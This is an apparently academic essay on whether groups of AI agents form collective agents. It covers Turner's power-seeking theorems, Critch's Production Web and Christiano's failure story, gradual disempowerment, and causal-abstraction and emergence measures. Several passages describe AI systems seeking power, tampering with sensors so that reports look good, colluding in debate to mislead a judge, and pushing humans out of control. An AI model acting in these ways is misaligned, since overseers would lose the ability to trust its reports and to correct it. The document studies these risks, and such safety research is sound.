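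In 2021 List compared group agents with AI systems. He argued that both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world, so they raise similar questions about responsibility and rights. He tentatively defended the view that some AI systems, like some corporations, could bear moral responsibility. According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his argument, List would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed to take over the liability. The comment replies that the first requirement is too demanding for current techniques, and that a liability agreement works only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

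List compares a single AI system to a corporation. The comparison gives no separate reason to think that several AI systems together make up one agent, although his conditions for agency could apply to them. Responsibility also differs from causation. A court can hold a company liable for what one employee did without settling whether any property of the company as a whole made a difference to what happened.

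### A formal definition of power

When people worry that AI systems will seek power, they mean control over what happens, for example through money, computers or the ability to avoid being switched off. "Power" means something different in the extra-power claim.

Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power in this sense in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A reward function R assigns the rewards and so represents a goal. The optimal value V*(s) is the most reward that an agent with that goal could collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state is then

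POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The average runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Under this definition, a state gives an agent power if the agent could do well at many different goals from there.

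Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent can move to an "off" state, where it stays forever, or to a junction that leads to three other states, and it can stay forever in whichever of the three it chooses. The power of the off state is 1/2, the average of one random number. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the largest of three. Moving to the junction therefore counts as seeking power, compared with moving to the off state. A very patient agent will also prefer the junction whenever the best of the three states has a higher reward than the off state, which is true for three-quarters of goals.

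Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain symmetries in the environment, keeping options open tends to give more power and to be optimal. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner stresses that power-seeking is relative and that power depends on the chosen distribution of goals. If most of the goals in the example gave a high reward for being off, the off state could have more power than the junction.

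The theorems are about optimal policies, the best possible behaviour for a given goal, and their results cover many possible goals taken together. A trained model is the product of one particular training process and may not be optimal for any goal. Its designers also did not pick its goal at random. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect capable agents with a wide range of goals to keep their options open, but they don't predict what any existing model will do.

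The definition also assumes one decision-maker, so to apply it to several, we have to decide whose choices count. Suppose two agents each control one switch, and the two switches together select one of four permanent states, again with random rewards. If we hold the second agent's switch fixed, the first can choose between two states and has power 2/3. If we treat the pair as a single decision-maker, it can choose among all four and has power 4/5. The pair's greater power comes entirely from how the switches work, so it exists whether or not the agents ever think of acting together. But the figure of 4/5 assumes that both agents serve the same reward function. If their reward functions differ, the pair may never reach the state that is best for either of them.

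"The network seeks power" can mean that the agents' combined actions move them into states from which a single decision-maker controlling them all could achieve more. That could be true even if each agent acted for unrelated reasons. The phrase can also mean, more strongly, that the network acts as one agent and gathers resources to pursue some goal. The theorems on optimal policies apply to this second meaning only after someone has shown that the network has such a goal.

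### Outcomes that no agent aims at

Andrew Critch, who works on the risks of AI to human survival, thinks a harmful outcome may not require such a goal. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agent carries out each step. He gives the everyday example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different moments. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

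Critch then tells several versions of a story about what he calls the Production Web. In the first, companies adopt software that automates management, and engineering is automated later. In the second, engineering is automated first. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up with the new companies and keep their role, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. In each version, firms that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated firms start trading mainly with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

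One could say that many agents destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part, or that competitive pressure did it by gradually excluding people from control. Critch regards the two accounts as compatible, much as chemistry and biology are compatible descriptions of a body, and he declines to call the process an agent. The first account suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against harming people, and the second suggests reducing the pressure to compete. Critch wants both. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained in a comment signed tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic" refers to decisions better explained by roles, such as producer and consumer, than by particular firms.

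Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what the people they serve want), disagreed in the comments on the post. He asked how the companies could all come to maximise production if none of the systems inside them cared about production. A company run by an aligned system would also automate, trade and grow, but it would then spend the proceeds as its shareholders wished, and they would want food and air. If the systems know they could do something much better for their owners and don't do it, they are misaligned. On this view, the danger in the story depends on how misaligned the individual systems are, and aligning each of them with its owners would remove most of it.

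Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly checks its plans with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip them, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same. Each executive follows its instructions, but the boards fail to reach an agreement they would all prefer. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. The dispute is therefore partly about whether to call that executive aligned.

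The rest of the disagreement between Christiano and Critch is about how much it costs to keep serving people. Christiano estimated that if one party saves 95% of its income while others save 99%, its share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. This is roughly right if the party loses 4% of its share each time the economy doubles. After about thirteen doublings, it would have 58% of its original share. Critch expected the costs of coordination to be much higher. If the party lost a quarter of its share at each doubling, it would end with about 2% of its original share.

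One of the other participants argued that aligned advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die, and that these few governments could force a slowdown. Another described two states that hand military decisions to well-meaning but incompetent AI systems. The systems commit to automatic retaliation, and a war starts that nobody wanted. Aligning each system with its own state would not prevent this. The first participant doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that forecast so badly.

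Christiano noted that his own 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, resembled Critch's in many ways. In it, people can no longer follow what automated factories, armies and auditors are doing, so they train AI systems to produce good results on every available measurement. The systems eventually seize or destroy the sensors, and the reports remain excellent. Every system has the same fault of trying to make things look good. Competition matters too, because no country can halt its automated economy alone without becoming militarily irrelevant.

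### Whether competitive pressure is a difference-maker

Critch's versions of the Production Web keep one group-level property, strong competitive pressure, and vary the individual behaviours that accompany it, and the ending stays the same. A difference-maker claim needs this kind of evidence, but Critch mostly varies who does what and when. In every version the firms are willing to give up human oversight for speed, so the ending could still depend on that shared willingness. Similarly, rearranging the five majority-copying agents leaves their result unchanged, but giving them a different rule could change it.

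Christiano's objection amounts to a variation that Critch left out, with strong pressure among well-aligned systems. If people would survive in that case, pressure alone does not guarantee the outcome. List and Menzies's first condition then fails, provided that the case counts as a realistic alternative.

Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, which corrects departures from a course. A firm that insists on human checks loses customers to one that has dropped them, so careful firms either change or disappear. Over time, pressure would then produce the dispositions that Christiano wants to change. The exclusion argument is weaker here, because last year's pressure is not made up of this year's dispositions. This account also adds no extra causal power, since the pressure consists of particular choices by customers, rivals and investors.

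Whether the loop is strong enough depends on how much a firm loses by staying careful, and the two men's estimates of that differ widely. The stories can't settle the question because their author chose the endings. Someone could test it in a simulated economy by varying the strength of competition while holding the firms' dispositions fixed, then doing the reverse. The firms would have to be able to adapt or fail, since that is how the loop is supposed to work.

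### Gradual disempowerment and patchwork intelligence

Two papers from 2025 apply similar reasoning to whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose influence over the main systems of society without a sudden takeover, a hostile machine or any single breakthrough in AI. Present trends and incentives could be enough. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that need shrinks as AI systems take over the work.

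The claim here is that an institution's dependence on people keeps their influence over it high. This is a difference-maker claim about a group-level variable, and evidence could count for or against it. For example, researchers could compare people's influence over institutions that automated the same tasks but still relied on their workers or citizens to different degrees. Kulveit and colleagues argue from where incentives lead, and they list more research and data collection among the requirements for prevention. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. If accidents, laws or shortages interrupted that progress, people would have time to respond, and anyone arguing from present trends would need to explain why people failed to do so.

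In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues start from capability instead of influence. They present the hypothesis that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of the mental work that people do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents with complementary skills. The agents might form organisations, as people form companies (the paper cites List and Pettit here), or trade in markets, where prices combine what each agent knows and wants. Either way, the group could do things that no member could do alone.

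That is an interaction claim about abilities, and it is plausible, since human firms and markets already do many things that no individual can. It is still a conjecture that a patchwork of AI agents will reach general intelligence. The two routes also differ in what they imply about goals. A company has a procedure for reaching decisions and people who act on them, so the argument from the discursive dilemma can apply to it. A market has prices but usually no procedure for deciding what it should do as a whole. Agents trading in one could acquire great power in the sense of the two switches without the market having any goal of its own. To show that such a network seeks power, one would need evidence about how it behaves when someone obstructs it, of the kind that investigators have begun to look for in real swarms.

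## Testing for a collective agent with causal models

An investigator can test whether a group keeps pursuing a goal when its circumstances change by building two causal models of the group. One model includes every agent, and the other treats the whole group as a single agent. If both models predict the same effect for each change, the simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

### Two routes to the same answer

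The five majority-copying agents are enough to show how the check works. It has four ingredients:

- The detailed model has ten variables: the option that each agent holds before a round and the option it holds afterwards.
- The simpler model has two variables: how many agents hold A before the round and how many hold it afterwards. Its rule is that three or more become five, and two or fewer become zero.
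- A state map turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one, in this case by counting.
- An intervention map pairs changes to the detailed model with changes to the simpler one. Setting the agents to A, B, A, B, A corresponds to setting the count to three.

An experimenter can find the final count after an intervention in two ways. She can set the five agents, run the round and count. Or she can translate the intervention into a starting count, such as three, set that count in the simpler model, and apply the model's rule. The simpler model is an abstraction if both methods give the same final count for every intervention she allows. Here they do, for all 32 starting arrangements.

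The check fails for the agents that copy the first agent, because a count of three can lead to either result and the simpler model can predict only one.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, stated the requirement for models that include chance. Let τ be the state map and ω the intervention map, and let P and Q be the distributions of outcomes in the detailed and simpler models. For every allowed intervention i,

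τ(P under do(i)) = Q under do(ω(i)).

If an experimenter can add one intervention to another in the detailed model, she must also be able to do so in the simpler one. Rubenstein and colleagues think we can view the macro-variables as "causal entities" when these conditions hold. For example, we can work out how heating a gas changes its pressure without tracking its molecules.

Someone persuaded by the exclusion argument would object to the word "entities". But the condition itself is close to the difference-maker claim, because it requires every allowed way of producing a given group-level value to have the same group-level effect. Passing the test therefore supports that claim for the interventions tested. It doesn't establish the interaction claim, since the condition doesn't cover what the agents do when tested alone. It also can't support the extra-power claim, because the simpler model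 has to match answers the experimenter could already calculate from the detailed one.

Total cholesterol is a macro-variable that fails. Some trials found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol is the sum of two types, one that raises the risk and one that lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. Some statisticians object to this ambiguity in macro-variables, and the two maps give an exact test for it.

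Averages can pass the test under the right conditions. Suppose that a rise of 1 in either kettle seller's costs raises the two sellers' prices by 0.8 in total. The average price then depends on the average cost, whichever seller's costs rose. If one seller's costs had a larger total effect than the other's, the average cost would not be enough to predict the average price. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. They stress that their results hold only for particular sets of allowed interventions and would fail for larger sets.

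### Restricting the maps

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition is too permissive. They start with an ordinary case. 99 people vote on a proposition, and a campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group is equally likely to respond to an advertisement. The simpler model keeps only each group's vote total and the winner. It works as long as the experimenter intervenes only on the advertisements. If she fixes the third voter's vote, no intervention in the simpler model clearly corresponds to that change.

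They then show that the definition can relate models that should count as different. One of their examples can be restated with two sellers whose prices are either high or low. In the first model, the leading seller's price determines the other's, while in the second the two prices are independent. Suppose the only intervention allowed in the first model is to set the leading seller's price, and the only one allowed in the second is to set both prices to the same value. If the intervention map pairs these interventions, each model counts as an exact transformation of the other. But the models differ in whether one seller's price affects the other's, which an investigator of collusion wants to know.

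Beckers and Halpern solve this by deriving the intervention map from the state map. The experimenter lists all the detailed states compatible with her intervention and translates each one into a state of the simpler model. If some intervention on the simpler model would allow exactly the resulting set, that intervention is the counterpart; otherwise there is none. If she sets all five copying agents, she fixes the count, so her intervention corresponds to setting the count. If she sets only the first agent to A, the count could be anything from one to five, and no intervention on the count allows exactly that range.

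Beckers and Halpern also require every state of the simpler model to correspond to some state of the detailed one. The two models must agree under all background conditions, so nobody can hide a disagreement by choosing a convenient probability distribution. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the simpler model also has a counterpart in the detailed one. In a constructive abstraction, which they expect to be the most useful kind, each macro-variable also has its own separate set of detailed variables.

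Overlapping groups are a problem for strong abstraction. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of pixels with one variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. Because the halves share pixels, setting one count can limit the values the other can take. Two teams of AI agents that share members would create the same problem.

### Treating a group as one agent

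*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) combines abstraction with causal games, which are causal models where some variables are decisions made by agents with goals. It counts a group as a collective agent if we can predict the group's behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. This test depends only on behaviour, whereas many philosophers also require the members to share intentions or think about one another.

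The causal models have two layers. One contains ordinary variables, such as the price of a kettle, and the other contains the mechanisms that set those variables, such as a program's pricing rule. A mechanism can depend on other mechanisms. For example, if customers become more sensitive to price, a vendor might retrain its program, which would change the pricing rule.

Jørgensen and colleagues call a mechanism an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if it responds to every context (a setting of all the other mechanisms) in a way the standard allows. The standard they mostly use is best response, which requires the rule with the highest expected utility given the context.

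By this definition alone, everything is an agent. A program that always charges 30, for example, maximises a utility function that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts. This excludes the program that always charges 30, but not a program whose rule varies haphazardly between contexts, because a constant utility function makes every rule a best response. To say anything informative about a group's goal, an investigator must also name a utility function that would make some responses irrational.

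### A pair that pursues reward when neither part does

Jørgensen and colleagues apply their definitions to actor-critic learning, a common way to train AI systems by trial and error. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility falls as the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward grows. The pair seems to pursue the reward, even though neither has the reward itself as its utility.

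The model has two actions and two states, X and Y. Suppose the first action leads to Y with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.7. The chance of a reward is 0.1 in X and 0.9 in Y. An accurate critic predicts 0.26 for the first action and 0.66 for the second, so the actor chooses the second. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first action. A single agent that wanted reward would have made the same choices.

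Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of these probabilities. The one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part model, and its agent gives best responses with the reward as its utility. This solves a puzzle from earlier work. A standard incentive test, applied separately to the actor and the critic, implies that neither has a reason to manipulate the state. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one could also draw the system as a single agent, which would have such a reason, but they did not argue for that model.

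The result depends on the critic being free to adjust. If someone fixed its predictions at 0.9 for the first action and 0.1 for the second, the actor would choose the first action whatever the rewards were. The one-agent model has no variable for the critic, so it cannot represent this intervention. "The pair pursues reward" stays true when the environment changes, but somebody who can tamper with the critic needs the two-part model. This is useful for safety because the critic is a place to intervene that the description of the pair leaves out.

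The example also gives some support to the interaction claim, since an actor tested with fixed predictions would never appear to pursue reward. But the whole calculation follows from the two parts and how they are connected, so the pair has no causal power beyond that. It is also an easy case, with one decision, a critic that predicts perfectly, and two parts that engineers designed to work together.

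### When a group is not an agent

Proposition 16 of the paper gives conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. It makes three assumptions:

- The group-level model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The mechanisms that make up the supposed group agent are independent, meaning that each keeps the same rule in every context.
- The state map preserves every difference between the inputs to the group's decision.

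The proof compares two contexts in the group-level model. Because the abstraction is strong, an intervention on the detailed model can produce each of them. The members' rules are the same in both contexts, so the members respond to any given input in the same way. The summary hasn't merged any inputs, so the group's response to each input is also the same in both contexts, and the group fails the non-triviality condition.

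The third assumption rules out a false appearance of agency. Suppose a pricing program follows a fixed rule based on its rival's price and its own stock, but the summary records only the rival's price. If the warehouse changes how it restocks, the program may seem to respond differently to the same price, but only because the summary omits stock.

Under the second assumption, a program that lowers its price whenever its rival does still has an independent mechanism if that rule never changes. Two such programs could hold the price of a kettle at 30 by punishing price cuts and still not be a non-trivial collective agent. But if the model also covers the training that produced their rules, and training under other market conditions would have produced different rules, the mechanisms are no longer independent and the proposition does not apply. An investigator of AI agents whose code no longer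 changes would therefore have to say whether her model includes their training.

Members who do respond to their context may still fail to form a collective agent, even when they want the same thing. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, but only 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. When both choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both. The one-agent model therefore leaves out an outcome that the pair can reach, so it is not a valid abstraction.

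This changes if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, and the pair counts as one agent that gives best responses. So whether a group is a collective agent can depend on how its members reason about one another, even if their goals and options stay the same. It is therefore risky to infer from shared instructions alone that a group of AI agents is a collective agent.

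### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to examine how well a group can be treated as an agent when the fit is only approximate. The simulation has 1,000 citizens divided among five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and are harmed by the world's total pollution. The researchers intervened by making citizens value pollution less, as a tax or a campaign might.

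In the detailed model, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens, meaning that no citizen could do better by changing only their own vote. The simpler model treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in the 1,000 citizens' preferences into changes in the five countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 other interventions. The baseline always predicted the pre-intervention pollution levels.

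They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under the random-dictator rule, it picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. The errors in the table are summed over the five countries.

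| Voting rule | Error of country model | Error of baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result was guaranteed in principle because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the country's utility function. The country model is therefore an exact abstraction, and the remaining error comes from the fitting. The median result is more informative because nobody had shown in advance that the model would fit. In the largest country, with 412 citizens, the average error was 0.035, compared with 0.479 for the baseline.

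The random dictator rule shows that a country with rational members need not have stable preferences of its own. Under the first two rules, the citizens' preferences determine what the country does, but under the random dictator rule, two countries with identical citizens can act quite differently because they drew different dictators. Once we know who the dictator is, though, the country behaves exactly like a single agent, the dictator. The neural network had to make a single prediction for each country without knowing the draw, so it failed partly because the draw was random. A model that predicted the distribution of outcomes might have done better.

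There is a further problem with reading the two successes as evidence of agency. In the country model, pollution in country c is

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q,

where Q is the world total, α_c reflects how much the country wants to pollute, and δ_c reflects how much it holds back as the world total rises. For any pollution levels at all, one can choose α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q) and the equation will fit. The neural network sets α_c for every country and sees the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, including those abroad. So it could in principle reproduce any voting rule without chance in it, whether or not the countries behaved like agents.

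The 500 new interventions partly address this worry, since a network that had only memorised its training cases would have done badly on them. The low errors show that pollution depends on the citizens' preferences in a regular, learnable way, but not that an agent model was needed, because the model was compared with a constant prediction rather than another flexible model. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens and then predict how the country responds to changes abroad. Jørgensen and colleagues do something close to this in a preliminary step for the first two rules, where they estimate each country's δ by changing preferences only in the other countries.

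### Maps that fit anything

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have met the same problem in a more extreme form. They use causal abstraction to argue that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test this, they run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were carrying out that algorithm. An alignment map specifies which part of the internal state stands for which variable in the algorithm.

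*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any network can be matched to any algorithm if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex and five assumptions hold. Roughly, the assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, no layer loses information about the input, each layer can lead to any output, the algorithm's steps fit into the order of the layers, and the network solves the task.

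Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on real networks. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another with the recipient's name. With complicated maps, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights and to small trained models that could not do the task. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the internal state, a 410-million-parameter model approached a perfect match only after full training.

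The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but Sutter and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee anyone could learn that map from limited data. In a simpler task, one of their algorithms never rose much above 50% with any kind of map, apparently because even the complicated maps were too small. So the problem is less severe in practice than in theory, but models that can't do a task still appeared to implement a method for doing it.

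Researchers could allow only linear maps, but they would miss anything a network stores non-linearly. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* cites strong evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a non-linear representation that realises a causal variable in a pretrained language model. It also links the choice of maps to which low-level interventions should count as evidence.

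The theorem is about single networks, and nobody has proved a version for groups of agents. But the same danger exists for groups, because Jørgensen and colleagues place few general limits on the intervention map and leave further restrictions to the context. Philosophers found a similar difficulty with proportionality, which depends on the choice of variables. An investigator of AI agents has one advantage over someone studying a neural network, because prices, votes and messages already have clear meanings. She can use a simple summary such as a count or an average, fix it before collecting any data, and test it on interventions she did not use to choose it. A description that passed such a test would be much better evidence for the difference-maker claim than one whose map she fitted afterwards.

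Nobody has yet reported such a test on language-model agents in this framework. The models in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* are small, with all the agents, options and goals specified by hand. They also describe equilibria, so they leave out agents that keep learning and never settle. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest debate as a future application, where two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth. This works only if the debaters do not pursue a common goal of misleading the judge. To apply Proposition 16, someone would first have to establish whether each debater's way of arguing changes with its opponent's.

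## Measuring emergence from data on groups of agents

To show that one causal model is an abstraction of another, an investigator has to propose the simpler model and test it. Some researchers have looked for a quicker way, using a number calculated from a group's behaviour that would be high whenever a group-level description captures something individual descriptions miss. Researchers use one such number, effective information, to compare how tightly causes and effects are linked in detailed and simplified descriptions of the same system. Another, synergy, measures the information that the agents' states carry together but not individually.

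### Effective information

Suppose each of two kettle-pricing programs charges either 22 or 30, so the pair has four possible states. If both charge 30, they stay there. From any of the other three states, the pair moves to each of those same three with probability 1/3.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, analyses a system with this structure. An experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is the average number of bits that her choice reveals about the next state, where one bit is enough to cut a set of equally likely possibilities in half. In symbols,

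EI = (1/n) × the sum over states sᵢ of D(next state after do(sᵢ) ‖ next state averaged over all interventions),

where n is the number of states and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the first distribution departs from the second.

Averaged over the experimenter's interventions, each of the four states is equally likely to come next. Setting both prices to 30 reduces the four possibilities to one, which gives 2 bits of information. Setting the pair to any other state leaves three possibilities, which gives log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The average over the four settings is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

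Grouping the three wandering states leaves only two states, "both at 30" and "not both at 30". Each always leads to itself, so setting either one reduces the possible next states from two to one. Effective information rises to 1 bit, even though the description is less detailed. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence.

Hoel explains this gain by comparing a system to a noisy communication channel. Someone who used all four states to send messages could attempt 2 bits per step but would make many errors. With the two grouped states, she could send only 1 bit per step, but it would always arrive intact. Grouping can also produce a gain without randomness, when several states lead to the same result. In a network of six deterministic logic gates, for example, it raises effective information from 2.43 bits to 3. Hoel concludes that the most detailed causal model of a system is not always the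 best one, and that some systems have a causal capacity that only a higher-level model fully uses.

A gain in effective information does not support the extra-power claim, because anyone with the four-state table for the kettle programs can work out the two-state table. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, took Hoel and others to be making a similar claim, that large-scale systems can contain causal information that does not reduce to causal information about their parts. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson's criticisms seemed to reflect a misunderstanding. In the 2016 paper, Hoel accepts supervenience.

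### The choice of interventions

The extra 0.19 bits come from a change in how often the experimenter sets each state. She sets both prices to 30 a quarter of the time when the description has four states, but half the time when it has two, with the other three states set 1/6 of the time each. If she uses these new proportions with the detailed description, setting any of the four states gives exactly 1 bit, so the detailed description also scores 1. For any grouping, the grouped description can never carry more information than the detailed one when both receive the same interventions.

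Hoel acknowledges this, describing grouping as a way of warping the distribution of interventions. He answers the objection that the experimenter imposes this distribution by arguing that a system's natural inputs may also have statistical regularities, some of which may match a higher-level model. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, reply that whether a given system receives such inputs is then an empirical question. A channel's capacity is what a sender could achieve with the best choice of inputs, and an inexperienced sender may achieve much less. They take effective information to show only a potential for causal emergence. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst concludes that the measure supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns what an investigator can learn from her interventions.

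Eberhardt and Lee also argue that the measure can group states that have different effects. In one of their three-state systems, one state leads to a particular state with probability 0.7, while another is about equally likely to lead to either of two states and seldom leads to the third. Maximising effective information still merges them. The theory gives an intervention on the merged state a definite effect by averaging over its members, but if one member keeps an animal alive and the other kills it, the average matches neither effect. Total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way because it combines LDL and HDL, which affect heart disease differently.

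The result can also depend on how often someone takes measurements. Eberhardt and Lee describe a system in which the measure merges two of the three states if the investigator looks one step ahead, but none if she looks two steps ahead. Similarly, someone who recorded kettle prices every day might find a group-level cause that they would not find by recording prices every second day, even though the programs had not changed.

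A high score therefore does not establish the difference-maker claim, because it can come from an average over realisers with different effects.

### Causal emergence 2.0

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory to score a description by how sufficient and how necessary its causes are. A cause is sufficient to the degree that its effect reliably follows it, and necessary to the degree that the effect would be unlikely without it. In its information-theoretic form, the score is determinism (how predictable the next state is) minus degeneracy (how far different states lead to the same results). The score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals effective information divided by log₂ n, the most information that n states could carry. For the kettle programs, the score rises from 0.81/2 = 0.41 with four states to 1 with two.

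Dividing by log₂ n lets the new measure detect cases that the old one missed. Hoel considers eight states in two blocks of four, where each state is equally likely to lead to any state in its own block. Effective information is 1 bit whether or not one treats each block as a single state, so the old measure finds no emergence. But this grouping raises the new score from 1/3 to 1. The gain shrinks as he makes each state more likely to lead back to itself, and it vanishes when every state always leads back to itself.

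The new version also no longer needs a uniform distribution to find emergence. If the experimenter uses the proportions 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 for the kettle programs, both descriptions carry 1 bit, but the detailed one scores 0.5 because its four states could have carried 2 bits. The gain now comes from dividing by this maximum. Hoel had pointed out a drawback of this division in 2016. He compared a light switch with a dial that has 256 settings, each giving a different brightness. The switch has an effective information of 1 bit and the dial 8 bits, which reflects how much more the dial controls, but both get 1 under the new score. Hoel allows a researcher to put the size of the system back in if she wants a single best description.

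Another change is more useful for testing the difference-maker claim. Hoel now discards any grouping that fails to reproduce the detailed system's behaviour over the next five steps from every starting state. This is close to the requirement for a causal abstraction, and it should rule out the half-dead animal. But the evidence that realisers are interchangeable then comes from this check rather than from the score, which measures how much uncertainty the grouping removed.

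The five agents that copy the majority and the five that copy the first agent get the same score for causal emergence, although in the second system a single agent decides everything. Each system has 32 possible arrangements, half of which lead to unanimity on A and half to unanimity on B. The detailed description of either system carries 1 bit out of a possible 5, so it scores 0.2. Grouping the arrangements by majority raises the first system's score to 1, and grouping them by the first agent's option does the same for the second. Someone who wants to know whether a group-level property makes the difference therefore has to look at which grouping produced the score.

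The earlier theory picked out one best level of description. The new one follows a path that starts with the most detailed description and moves through successively coarser ones, and it measures the gain each step adds. Hoel calls the spread of these gains "emergent complexity". It is 2.07 bits in an eight-state system with intermediate structure and 1.67 bits in a similar system without it. The result depends on the path, and the number of groupings grows very quickly with the number of states. *Engineering Emergence* (2025), by Jansma and Hoel, extends the analysis from a single path to a system's full multiscale structure. But ten agents with two options each have 1,024 joint states, and language-model agents have far more than two options, so no one could put such a group into every one of its states.

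### Synergy and prediction from records

Synergy is a suitable measure when researchers have only a record of what the agents did. Suppose two agents each choose A or B at random, and we want to predict whether their choices match. Knowing one agent's choice doesn't help, but knowing both gives the answer, so the pair carries 1 bit of synergy about whether they match. If both agents always chose the same option, each would carry the same information about that option, and this shared information is called redundancy.

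Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, build a definition of causal emergence on this idea. Roughly, a feature of the group is causally emergent if it gives information about the group's future that no single agent's present state gives. Their definition does not require anyone to group states first, and they offer a practical criterion for large systems. Let Vₜ be the feature at time t, such as the majority option, let Xⱼ,ₜ be the state of agent j, and let I be mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The criterion is

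Ψ = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − the sum over agents j of I(Xⱼ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁).

If Ψ is positive, the feature is causally emergent. A negative value is inconclusive, because the sum counts information repeatedly when several agents share it.

Suppose the five majority-copying agents start at random. The present majority fully determines the next majority, so it provides 1 bit of information about it. Each agent's option provides only 0.10 bits, or 0.52 summed over all five, so Ψ is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. After the first round, all five hold the same option and each one provides the full bit, so Ψ drops to 1 − 5 = −4, although the rule hasn't changed. For the agents that copy the first agent, the present majority provides 0.10 bits about the next majority and the first agent's option provides 1 bit, so Ψ is about −0.9. The criterion thus separates the two groups, which have the same score under causal emergence 2.0.

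Rosas and colleagues use causal terms for predictive relationships. They speak of "downward causation" when a group feature predicts the future of particular agents, and of "causal decoupling" when it predicts something about the group's future that concerns no particular agent. They say that in observational data "causality" should be understood in Granger's sense, as the ability to predict. Finding either relationship in such data is therefore not evidence that a group acts on its own agents.

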